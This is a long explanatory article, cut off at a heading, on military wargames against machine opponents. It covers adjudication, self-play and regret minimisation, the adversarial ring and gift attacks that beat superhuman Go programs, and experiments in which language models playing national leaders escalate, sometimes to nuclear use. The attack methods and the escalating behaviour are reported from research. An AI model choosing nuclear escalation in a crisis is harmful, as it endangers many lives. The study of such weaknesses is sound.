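# Military wargames against autonomous machine opponents, and the limits of what they show

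## What a military wargame is and what planners ask of it

A military wargame is a structured contest in which people, or software in their place, make decisions for opposing sides of an imagined conflict and face the consequences the game assigns. Armed forces have played wargames since the 1820s, when a Prussian officer, von Reisswitz, and his son wrote rules for manoeuvring troops on a map. The chief of the Prussian General Staff introduced the game to his army in 1824, and the US Naval War College took up wargaming in 1887. Some players still move counters on a paper map, and others give orders through a computer. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, offers both kinds and mixtures of the two, according to its *Defence Wargaming Centre* page. For most of this history, the opponent was another officer. Armed forces now also want to play against autonomous machine opponents and use what they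 learn in real plans.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) acknowledges that there is no single agreed definition of "wargame". The Ministry's working definition centres on players whose decisions affect events and are affected by them. NATO's wargaming handbook calls for players who make decisions, game mechanics that create friction, and feedback to the players on the results of their decisions.

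A simulation is narrower than a wargame. It is a computer model that calculates what happens to forces over time, with or without human players. A wargame can use a simulation to calculate the results of players' decisions, but an analyst who runs a missile-defence model a thousand times overnight, with nobody making choices for either side, has not run a wargame.

In a live exercise, real troops, ships and aircraft move over real ground and sea. The wargame designer Peter Perla, whose definition appears in Wargame Developments' *Wargaming*, excludes actual military forces from wargames. The Ministry of Defence uses a looser definition and counts the US Navy's fleet manoeuvres of the 1920s and 1930s as "live wargames". Perla's definition is more useful for judging results, because a live exercise is subject to real weather, breakdowns and tired crews, whose effects a wargame's designers have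 to assume. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario, and usually nobody plays an enemy who can thwart their plans, though some people also apply the term to games with two competing teams.

### One move, from orders to a new situation

Blue is the side whose plans the game tests, and Red is its opponent. A control team runs the game by supplying events, deciding what each side can see, and ruling on what each side's orders achieved, which is called adjudication. Play advances in moves, each representing a stated period of time in the scenario.

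Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield (2025), in *War Room*, the US Army War College's online journal, describe Pacific Strategy, a teaching game in which China invades Taiwan after a Taiwanese declaration of independence and student teams plan for the two sides. A move begins when the faculty, acting as control team, hand out an intelligence report and orders from higher headquarters. Each team has an hour to submit a reconnaissance plan, and the faculty then reveal some of the hidden enemy units. The team then presents its own orders in a written concept of operations (usually five to ten pages), a map of intended unit movements, and a half-hour briefing to the faculty.

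The next step is adjudication, which *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* defines as the examination of the resources that players commit and the actions they propose. The War College faculty discussed the main results and loaded both teams' plans and the scenario book into a large language model (a program that generates text from patterns it has learned). They asked it to find where the two plans clashed and to recommend an outcome. Where the plans led to large-scale combat, the faculty decided the result themselves and took the loss figures from the model. After one Chinese assault, the southern landing had failed with the loss of about 70% of two amphibious brigades, while in the north one brigade, down to about 40% of its strength, held part of the port of Taichung. An instructor briefed the main points immediately, a fuller report followed within the hour, and the next move started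 from the new situation.

The control team also decides how much simulated time each day of play covers. In Pacific Strategy, the first day covers a six-month crisis, and the third covers 72 hours of fighting in two moves.

That 70% came from the language model, not a combat model. The language model generated approximate losses from the list of units in the scenario handbook, for a battle whose winner the faculty had already picked. Spahr and his co-authors also say that instructors adjusted outcomes to make students deal with particular problems, such as finding the resources to recover a disabled ship. This is good practice in a classroom, but the same number would be worthless in a briefing on Taiwan's coastal defences.

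*Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) describes a different approach at the Naval War College. Experts on the control team debate each engagement, consult probability tables that specialists agreed on at earlier meetings, and roll dice.

### Teaching, exploring and estimating

Planners and educators use such games for three purposes. A teaching game succeeds if the players make better decisions afterwards, whatever happened on the map. An exploratory game succeeds if it reveals a difficulty or an option that nobody had considered. An estimating game is meant to predict who would win a real war, how long it would take, and what the losses would be. In 1966, Francis McHugh of the Naval War College advised designers to aim a game at giving commanders either experience or information, and to treat the other as a by-product. His "information" includes both exploring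 and estimating, the two purposes that people most often confuse.

A British game of 1905 shows how easily that happens. Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months playing out a war between Germany and France, with his staff as umpires. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 transports were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. Anyone could check the shipping finding by counting ships in port, but nobody could check the game's estimate that France would fall before Britain and Belgium could intervene. Britain reworked its mobilisation and its cross-Channel plans after the game, so the war that came in 1914 differed from the one Grierson had played.

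The Ministry of Defence describes this as possibly the first time a wargame changed British history, and the shipping result may well have done so. But its handbook also lists the Entente Cordiale among the actions that followed the game, although Britain and France signed it in April 1904, the year before. Accounts of successful wargames tend to become exaggerated as people retell them, so they need the same checking as the games.

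Admiral Nimitz's remark about the Pacific war is also about exploring. He said that officers at the Naval War College had played the war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. He meant that many players trying many things had met most of the situations beforehand, not that any one game had forecast the result. The situation they missed came from an opponent using his forces in a way they had not pictured.

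Of the three uses, a war plan officially relies on exploring. The Ministry of Defence describes planning games as a way to examine a plan rigorously and find its risks. Staffs play out each course of action against the enemy's likely replies. A course of action is a candidate plan that says which forces do what, where and when. But a commander who chooses one over another has to believe that it would turn out better, and that belief is an estimate, whether or not anyone puts a number on it. The plan therefore also relies on estimating, the use that wargames support least well. Compton and colleagues, who run games for the US Navy, say flatly that wargames are not predictive models.

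Others in the same armed forces describe wargames differently. In MilitarySpot's *Wargaming Towards Victory in the Indo-Pacific*, Lieutenant Colonel Wynndee Young, who manages the Marine Corps' wargaming capability programme, calls wargaming "a robust validation tool for our force design and future spending" and a source of concrete data for Congress. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory is more cautious on its *Wargaming Division* page, which describes wargame findings as one part of a larger body of evidence and says they feed into live-force experiments and doctrine reviews.

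Press reports can drop that caution. In April 2026 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* opened by reporting that the US Air Force, on its current path, would be unable to repel a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2035. The claim was based on a game with about 60 participants at the Mitchell Institute, a think tank of the Air & Space Forces Association. The organisers split Blue into two teams and gave them different mixes of aircraft. This is a sensible way to explore what each mix makes possible, but it gives a weak estimate of the outcome, because two teams are too few to separate the effect of the aircraft from that of the people commanding them.

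### Two kinds of machine opponent

A machine opponent is either an opposing force or a software agent that chooses its actions without a person approving each one. The two cases put different demands on a game.

One kind of machine opponent is a state that fields autonomous weapons or uses AI to plan. American practice gives some idea of what such a state looks like from the outside. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury. A planning tool does not meet the definition if an officer weighs every proposal it makes. But if the officer has only a few seconds for each proposal and nearly always agrees, the other side will find it hard to tell the difference. Either way, the opponent still has a government, which has war aims,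 can fear losses and can accept a ceasefire. The people playing Red can study that government's doctrine and past behaviour, but they also have to account for what the machines change.

AI systems may change the risk of inadvertent escalation, where a conflict grows because one side reads the other's action as more threatening than intended. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), argues that AI systems could send escalatory signals that leaders never intended, faster than people can correct them. The group offers this as a warning and cites no game in which it happened.

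The other case is a set of AI agents that pursue some goal without any government or company directing them or being able to call them off. The usual method of playing Red doesn't work here, because the agents have no doctrine to read, no capital to threaten, and nobody who could sign an agreement and enforce it. Before the first move, the control team has to invent the agents' aims, their capabilities, and what they need to keep running, and much of the result will depend on those assumptions.

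### How far armed forces now rely on games

A clear recent example is the US Air Force's GE 26, a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026 in Alexandria, Virginia. It had more than 150 participants, including leaders from Pacific Air Forces and planners from allied countries. They played more than six moves, each representing 24 hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026). The results went to the Secretary and the Chief of Staff of the Air Force to inform decisions on future concepts and the shape of the force. This use of the results makes GE 26 an executive game in British terminology, rather than a training game.

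GE 26 was also the first working use of WarMatrix, a platform that connects the Air Force's existing models and databases with AI tools. The service had asked industry in November 2025 for a move from analog methods to "a fully digitized and scientific approach", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*. In briefing slides, the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* team claims that more than 150 users cut the time needed to develop wargames and operation plans by 70 to 80%. The slides give the old time as 12 to 18 months per game, but Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force strategy official, gave it as six months to a year in a speech that Heckmann (2026) covered. Depending on which baseline is right, a game would now take between five weeks and five months. The claim comes from the people building the system, gives no method, and covers only speed,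 so it doesn't show whether the games' results are accurate.

Still, that claim describes one tool that produces both wargames and operation plans, which leaves fewer steps between a game result and a plan.

The Air Force is less settled on who should adjudicate. It promises to keep human judgment central in its account of GE 26. But according to the slides, every engagement is adjudicated with outcomes from AFSIM, the service's combat simulation, and Lawhead has said he wants to automate adjudication rather than rely on human controllers, according to DSEI Gateway. Compton and colleagues object to automated adjudication. They argue that players can dispute a person's reasons for ruling that a carrier survives a missile salvo but tend to accept the same ruling from a model, even though its data about a future war are incomplete and speculative. They propose running simulations beforehand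 and giving human adjudicators a range of outcomes to draw on.

WarMatrix is part of a wider push for military AI. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in AI. One of them, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and the feedback that links simulation with development and operations, "to ensure we stay ahead of AI-enabled adversaries". Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted users to give a first demonstration of each project within six months, and he told every military department to name at least three more projects to follow. The Air Force labels WarMatrix as one of these. Exercises and experiments that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems now face a budget review, which gives the people who run them a reason to include AI whether or not they need it to answer their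 question.

Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks the American wargaming system cannot currently do what planners ask of it. The group complains that there is no department-wide framework for designing games or turning their lessons into policy, and that the central archive is full of incompletely documented exercises. It has an interest in pointing out these problems because it wants Congress to fund a joint centre, but poor records would be a serious fault in any method meant to help people learn from repeated games.

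China is Red in both the Army War College's game and the Mitchell Institute's. Americans wrote the scenarios, so neither game is evidence of how Chinese staffs use AI in their own wargaming. A Chinese machine opponent in an American game is likewise an American assumption until someone checks it against Chinese practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions that Beijing, like Washington, is introducing AI-enabled military technologies, but it is referring to weapons in general and identifies no Chinese game or programme.

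From 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, the Marine Corps plans to have service members, government civilians and contractors play online against an AI-controlled adversary built by the company Strategy Robot, according to Harper (2026), *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*. The official announcement calls the tournament a step towards "integrating Super Intelligence into wargaming". "Super Intelligence" here is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, and does not have its ordinary meaning of a system far beyond human ability. President Trump told federal agencies to make the substitution in an executive order of 29 September 2026, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order gives the new term the meaning that federal law already gives the old one, as the full text in Hindustan Times'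 *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* confirms. That broad definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. The president's science adviser has 60 days from the order to propose a separate definition. Until one takes effect, the phrase in a US military document does not indicate how capable the machine is.

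## How a machine opponent is put into a game

Designers can put a machine opponent into a wargame in two main ways. People can move its pieces under written rules about what the machine can do, or a program can choose its moves. A control team can also have a language model play Red, the opposing side, or script a rogue AI's actions in advance. In each case, designers have to decide a lot about the machine before anyone plays. When Red represents a human force and does something implausible, officers who have studied that force can object. Few people know autonomous forces that well, so the designers' assumptions about them are likely to be challenged less.

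### People playing machines under written rules

*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a small experiment with written rules at RAND, an American think tank. The researchers changed the rules of a commercial tabletop wargame and its engagement statistics, the numbers that determine what happens when one unit fires on another. An American Blue force fought a Russian Red force at company level, which usually means 100 to 200 soldiers a side.

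The new rules added remotely operated combat vehicles, which a soldier drives and whose weapons the soldier fires over a radio link, and fully autonomous ones, which find and engage targets by themselves. The rules also added vehicles with software that gives a better picture of the surroundings, and countermeasures including jamming, which drowns out radio signals.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are too expensive to lose* describes a baseline game, in which Blue had remotely controlled robots, and an AI game set in the 2030s, in which Blue had AI-controlled robots. Red had conventional armoured vehicles in both, so neither game had a machine opponent. A designer who wanted to give the robots to Red would do it the same way, by deciding how far each vehicle sees, how often it hits, whether it may fire without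 human approval, and what it does when it loses radio contact.

Remotely operated vehicles had distinct disadvantages compared with autonomous and crewed vehicles, and the other side could easily exploit these. Players sent the robots ahead as armed reconnaissance, often explicitly as bait. Red mostly didn't need to move, because reconnaissance and artillery in the game were too limited to force it out of position.

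The rules of a wargame can decide a result that the players seem to discover. For example, an invented rule might give a jammer a one-in-two chance each turn of cutting a vehicle's link, and a remotely operated vehicle can't fire without its link. In an average turn, two out of four remotely operated vehicles will fire, while four autonomous vehicles will all fire. Autonomy then seems to double Blue's firepower, but the doubling follows from the rule. If the designer lowers the chance of losing the link to one in ten, the advantage shrinks to about 11%. RAND's finding about remote control probably comes at least partly from the game's rules. It gives engineers a reason to examine the radio link, but they would still have to jam real radios to learn how bad the problem is.

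The use of robots as bait is more interesting because the players came up with it themselves. But the tactic depends on how valuable each robot is. Military & Aerospace Electronics raises the question of what happens if the robots are too valuable to lose. A commander with six real robots and no replacements until next year might keep them well behind the infantry. If a game has no penalty for losing robots, players will give up cardboard ones without much thought and often use them as bait.

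A person who picks the moves of an "autonomous" vehicle can see the table, recognises a feint, and never mistakes a tractor for a tank unless a rule forces the mistake. The piece therefore has the game statistics of a machine but is played with human common sense. Designers can write rules for the errors they expect, such as a fixed chance of firing on the wrong target, but not for the errors nobody has thought of, which a planner would most like to learn about.

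The journal version, *An experiment in tactical wargaming with platforms enabled by artificial intelligence* (2025), explains that the RAND team based the rules partly on the US Army's evolving plans. The team also let vehicles detect, identify and engage targets without human intervention, which the Army did not envision at the time. The rules therefore involved guesses about both policy and technology. Anyone writing the same rules for a Russian or Chinese Red force would also have to guess at that government's policy, with less information.

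Two games, like the Mitchell Institute's two teams, are too few to separate the effect of the equipment from that of practice or luck. Players on both sides also discussed the machines' strengths and weaknesses throughout, and changed how they used them as a result. A real enemy would not join in such a discussion. Tarraf and colleagues, who were not trying to forecast a battle, recommend games like theirs for helping soldiers and engineers work out together what a robotic vehicle needs to do, and open discussion between the sides helps with that.

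### Software that computes its own moves

Automating the players is an old idea. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) describes a RAND system for studying worldwide conventional and nuclear war. Software could replace any or all of the players. The system combined combat simulations with AI models, including expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists. An expert system plays faster than a person, but its decisions come from those rules.

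The newer approach is to let a program find its own strategy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pursued this in a now-completed programme. On its page *Constructive Machine Learning Battles with Adversary Tactics*, the agency describes the aim as a brigade-sized AI Red that adapts to what Blue does and reacts in ways human role-players could not easily replicate. Self-play and regret minimisation are the most important techniques for understanding such an opponent.

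#### Self-play

In self-play, a program learns by playing many games against copies of itself. The best-studied examples come from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. One is KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues examined it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

KataGo has a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before playing a move, the program looks ahead through possible continuations, using the network to choose which ones to explore. This search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. KataGo plays whole games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates come closer to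 the actual results. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. KataGo's training has used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100, a graphics processor for AI work.

People don't have to give the program a strategy, but they do have to give it the rules of the game and a definition of winning. In Go, both are exact. In a military simulation, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that turns what happens into a score for the program to increase. *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study of AI help in planning air missions, warns that reward functions can change an AI's behaviour drastically and often unexpectedly. A reward that counts enemy aircraft destroyed but ignores Blue's own losses favours attacks that no air force would order.

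The same study notes that a simulator has to balance speed against accuracy. Self-play pushes designers towards speed because the program needs so many games. A model that takes an hour to simulate one missile salvo may be fine for an analyst with one question, but it is too slow for a program that has to learn from a million salvoes.

#### Regret minimisation

In this technique, the regret for a move is what it would have earned minus what the chosen move earned. A program that minimises regret plays a round, calculates the regret for every move it did not make, and adds each figure to that move's running total. It then plays the moves with the largest positive totals more often. At the end, it averages all the strategies it used.

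Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the steps of putting a machine opponent into a game. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The program starts by choosing each move a third of the time.

1. In the first round it happens to play rock, the opponent plays paper, and the program scores −1. Paper would have scored 0, which is 1 better. Scissors would have scored 1, which is 2 better. The running totals are now 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors.
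2. The program turns the totals into chances. In the second round it plays paper a third of the time, scissors two thirds of the time, and rock never.
3. Suppose it plays scissors and the opponent plays rock, for another −1. Rock would have been 1 better and paper 2 better, so the totals become 1, 3 and 2. The chances for the third round are one sixth rock, one half paper and one third scissors.

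The strategy changes sharply from round to round, so the averaging matters. If two copies of the program play rock-paper-scissors against each other for long enough, their average strategies approach playing each move a third of the time. This is the game's equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

This has a mathematical guarantee in two-player games where one side's gain is always the other's loss. If neither player's regret exceeds a small amount ε per round after many rounds, neither could gain more than 2ε a round by switching from its average strategy to another. As ε approaches zero, the pair of average strategies approaches an equilibrium.

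Counterfactual regret minimisation extends this bookkeeping to games with many decisions and hidden information. The program keeps separate totals for each situation it can distinguish, and weights each regret by how likely chance and the other players' choices were to lead to that situation. Programs using this method can beat professional poker players, though Wang and colleagues note that it works less well as the number of possible situations grows.

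Poker looks more like war than Go does, since commanders can't see all of the enemy's forces. But an equilibrium strategy's guarantee depends on conditions that a war doesn't meet. Both sides can come out of a war worse off than they started, or agree to stop, and third countries can join in. The guarantee also covers only the game that the program solved. If designers make a naval battle solvable by leaving out the option of retreating into a neutral port, an equilibrium of the simplified battle offers no protection against an enemy who takes that option.

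### What Blue learns from a predictable Red

A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does than optimal play when the opponent makes the best possible reply. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random a third of the time earns an average of 0 against any opponent, so its exploitability is 0.

Now suppose that the Red in a simulator plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Blue practises against it and compares its options:

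| Blue always plays | Against rock (half of rounds) | Against paper (a quarter) | Against scissors (a quarter) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Paper is the best reply, so Red's exploitability is 0.25. Blue learns to always play paper and wins twice as many rounds as it loses. But when the real Red plays scissors, Blue loses 1 per round. Training against a slightly flawed opponent has given Blue a strategy with an exploitability of 1, four times that of the opponent it trained against.

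Exploiting a weakness can still be right. A Blue that always plays the equilibrium gains nothing from Red's tendency to play rock, and a commander with good intelligence about an enemy's habits should use it. If *p* is the chance that the real Red plays as the simulated one did, and Red otherwise plays scissors, "always paper" earns 0.25*p* − (1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only if *p* is above 0.8, so Blue should be more than 80% confident in its model of Red before acting on what it learned. Playing paper half the time and the equilibrium the other half doesn't lower this threshold, because it halves both the gain and the loss.

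An analyst can calculate a program's exploitability exactly in a small game. Large games have too many possible replies to check, so researchers train an attacker against the program and measure how much the attacker wins. A win shows a real weakness, but the result is only a minimum estimate of exploitability, because a better attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed.

### Large holes in superhuman Go programs

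Wang and colleagues applied this test to KataGo, which was far better than any human. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the network's inner workings. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary learned to get KataGo to end the game too early by passing, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when that could make it lose, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

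The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched version. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without look-ahead, and most games against KataGo at full strength. In games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. A commander who relied on such a program's confidence to signal danger would get no useful warning.

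The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. This cycle, like the one in rock-paper-scissors, occurs even with a player as strong as KataGo, although many people would expect such cycles to disappear at that level. A win over KataGo is therefore very weak evidence of how the winner would do against other opponents, including much weaker ones.

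People could use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Players had been using KataGo as a partner and coach since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness until a program built to look for weaknesses found it.

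#### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then won almost no games. After further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won nearly half its games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much of this special training. In each of nine rounds, they also trained a defender against the latest attacker and then a new attacker against that defender. They built a third Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network type caused the weakness.

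The table gives the attackers' results in both studies. Visits are roughly the number of positions the defending program examines before each move. More visits make the program stronger, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 KataGo becomes superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defending program | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
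| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, with more such training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, with more such training | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo May 2024, with more positions added | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
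| Winner of the nine-round arms race | Last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Winner of the nine-round arms race | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Winner of the nine-round arms race | The same new attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. Adding examples of the ring attack to the training data had not fixed this weakness. Even within the ring attack, small variations in the shape of the stones could beat a defender that had trained on earlier shapes. To a person, the variations look much alike and are about equally easy to handle.

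With the defences, attacks in general needed more computing than before, and the new attack on the winner of the arms race nearly always failed once the defender searched 4,096 positions a move. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence in the arms race. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, and the one that beat the arms-race winner 81% of the time took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender.

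Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but after the vision transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues pointed to self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that they all misjudge. Both teams suggest other training methods that might do better, including ones that use a population of different opponents or aim more directly at an equilibrium, as regret minimisation does. Neither team tested those methods against the ring attack, so the results don't show that every game-playing AI has a weakness this serious.

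*When Actions Disappear* (2026) offers some evidence from games other than Go. It reports tests in poker and other games where an attacker could remove some of a self-trained program's options. Removing carefully chosen options did much more harm than removing options at random. In versions of Leduc, a simplified poker used in research, the attacker's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 possible states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Further training didn't help the programs recover. These games are tiny, and ordinary poker doesn't let players remove each other's options, but doing so is a normal aim in war, for example by cratering a runway or blocking a strait.

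Designers of a military game could test their own Red with such methods before using it. This is now easier than it was for the Go researchers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a technique that looks for situations where an agent goes wrong. It doesn't require training a new opponent first and isn't limited to one type of agent. A Red that held up under a thorough search for such failures would deserve more trust than one that had only beaten some officers.

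### The Mindgame tournament

The Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament is the current test of a machine opponent against military players. Applications close on 14 November and play runs from December to April, so there are no results as of October 2026.

Play takes place in Command Professional Edition, a commercial computer wargame. According to Marine Corps Gazette's *Wargaming with Command Professional Edition* (2021), the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory has used the game since January 2020 because the Laboratory wanted a tool to simulate modern warfare and produce numbers for force design. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* reports two scenarios, one between two carrier strike groups and one with a drone swarm. Strategy Robot's agent plays the opponent, and a separate language model will help players review their finished games.

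In an announcement quoted by Harper, the organisers describe the agent as "not a scripted computer opponent". They say it uses "strategic-reasoning and computational game-theory techniques" to generate and evaluate courses of action, anticipate opponents and adjust its strategy during a game. Computational game theory is a broad field that includes regret minimisation, and neither Harper nor MeriTalk reports which technique Strategy Robot uses here, how it trained the agent, or how the agent has performed against people so far.

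KataGo has no script. It evaluates the position at every turn, predicts its opponent's replies and changes its plans, but it still lost to the same ring tactic in game after game because adjusting during a game doesn't require learning between games. If the Mindgame agent stays the same for four months, a player who finds a weakness in January can keep exploiting it until April. Scores from December and March will come from games against different versions of the agent if Strategy Robot updates it during that time.

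The scoring can also overstate the ability of people who have time to play a lot. Participants may play the machine as many times as software licences allow. They must complete at least five games in each scenario, and their final score combines the averages of their five best games in each. A player with a one-in-five chance of winning each game has a 58% chance of collecting at least five wins over 25 games of a scenario. If a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, those five wins would give the player a perfect average of 1. The real scores may be more finely graded, but the rule will still favour people who play more games.

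That is a reasonable way to run a competition meant to get people practising, but a poor way to find out whether humans or the machine are better. Marine Corps University, which also runs Mindgame, uses a fairer format in the qualifying rounds of its Commandant's Cup. Two people play two simultaneous games, with the sides swapped in the second, so neither benefits from having the stronger fleet. MeriTalk's account of the Mindgame rules mentions no such swap.

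The players won't be typical officers either, because the university prefers applicants who already know Command and selects partly on wargaming experience. A result such as "humans won 40% of games" would describe enthusiasts who know the software. Some of their wins may come from knowing quirks in how Command models a missile or a radar, which would not help them at sea.

The tournament could still produce valuable data, because determined people playing repeated games will be searching for weaknesses in the agent. The organisers would need to publish every game in the order played, along with the version of the agent. If a player goes suddenly from steady losses to steady wins, and the wins all follow the same odd pattern, the player has probably found a trick like the ring that works in the naval game. If the improvement is gradual and the winning games differ from one another, the player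 has more likely learned to fight better. Prizes for the highest scores give players a reason to keep a good trick secret until April, so the game records will be more reliable than what players say before then.

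## Language models playing the adversary

Game-theoretic agents like the one in Mindgame need exact rules and a score, but a language model can play without them. A control team can give it the role of a president, a general or a whole government and ask what it does next. Several research groups have run crisis games this way since 2024. Their best-known finding is that the models readily turn to nuclear weapons, but the game that produced the most widely reported figure rewarded escalation.

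### How a language model takes a turn

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software around it picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model keeps no record of the game between requests, so at every move the software has to send it everything a player should know.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes one of the more elaborate set-ups, in which two models lead invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model receives:

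- a role, such as President Alpha, who is cautious and afraid of looking weak, or Premier Beta, who is unpredictable and takes risks;
- the situation, including the crisis, both sides' forces and the balance of territory;
- a memory of earlier turns, in which older events fade unless the opponent went far beyond what it had announced;
- a list of 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, in words only.

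The model first writes an assessment of the situation and its opponent. It then predicts the opponent's next action. Finally, it chooses a public signal and a private action, which don't have to match. Both sides choose at the same time.

The program gives each action a number, hidden from the models, of up to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The side with the higher number generally gains territory in proportion to the difference. Each nuclear-level action has a 5 to 15% chance of being accidentally replaced by one that is one to three steps higher, and the opponent can't tell that this was an accident. The program then deducts losses, updates the record and sends both models the new situation. A side wins outright when its territorial lead reaches 5 points.

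Other designers let the model write its orders freely, and a person or another program works out what the orders achieve. A fixed menu of orders makes results easier to count, but it can leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, checked how often this happens. They asked eight models single questions about nuclear policy instead of having them play a game. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. The alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

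Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who watches a language model play one game has therefore seen only one of many games the same set-up could have produced.

### The first experiments

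In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and five colleagues had language models lead invented countries and choose from a list of actions. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief on the work, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), all five models showed some form of escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. The experiment had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have escalated just as much.

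*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares human players with language models in a different game. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised the US president in a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese maritime militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait (an earlier version of the study covered 107 experts). In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the militia.

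Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each played the same game. For each simulated team, one model wrote a discussion between six advisers, about 1,050 words per move, and then the team's decisions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the game's 21 actions. That number fell to 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

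The models were less aggressive in some ways. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

One test suggests that language models may be poor at simulating a particular commander. The researchers described the simulated advisers as pacifists in some runs and as aggressive sociopaths in others, but the teams' actions did not differ significantly. The advisers also hardly argued, and the researchers describe their discussions as having a "farcical harmony". A control team that asks such a model for a reckless general and a cautious one might get two that behave alike.

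The simulated and human teams all played Americans. The study therefore tests whether a model can imitate US advisers, for whom the researchers had data, and provides little evidence of how well it would imitate the Chinese leadership.

### Payne's nuclear crises

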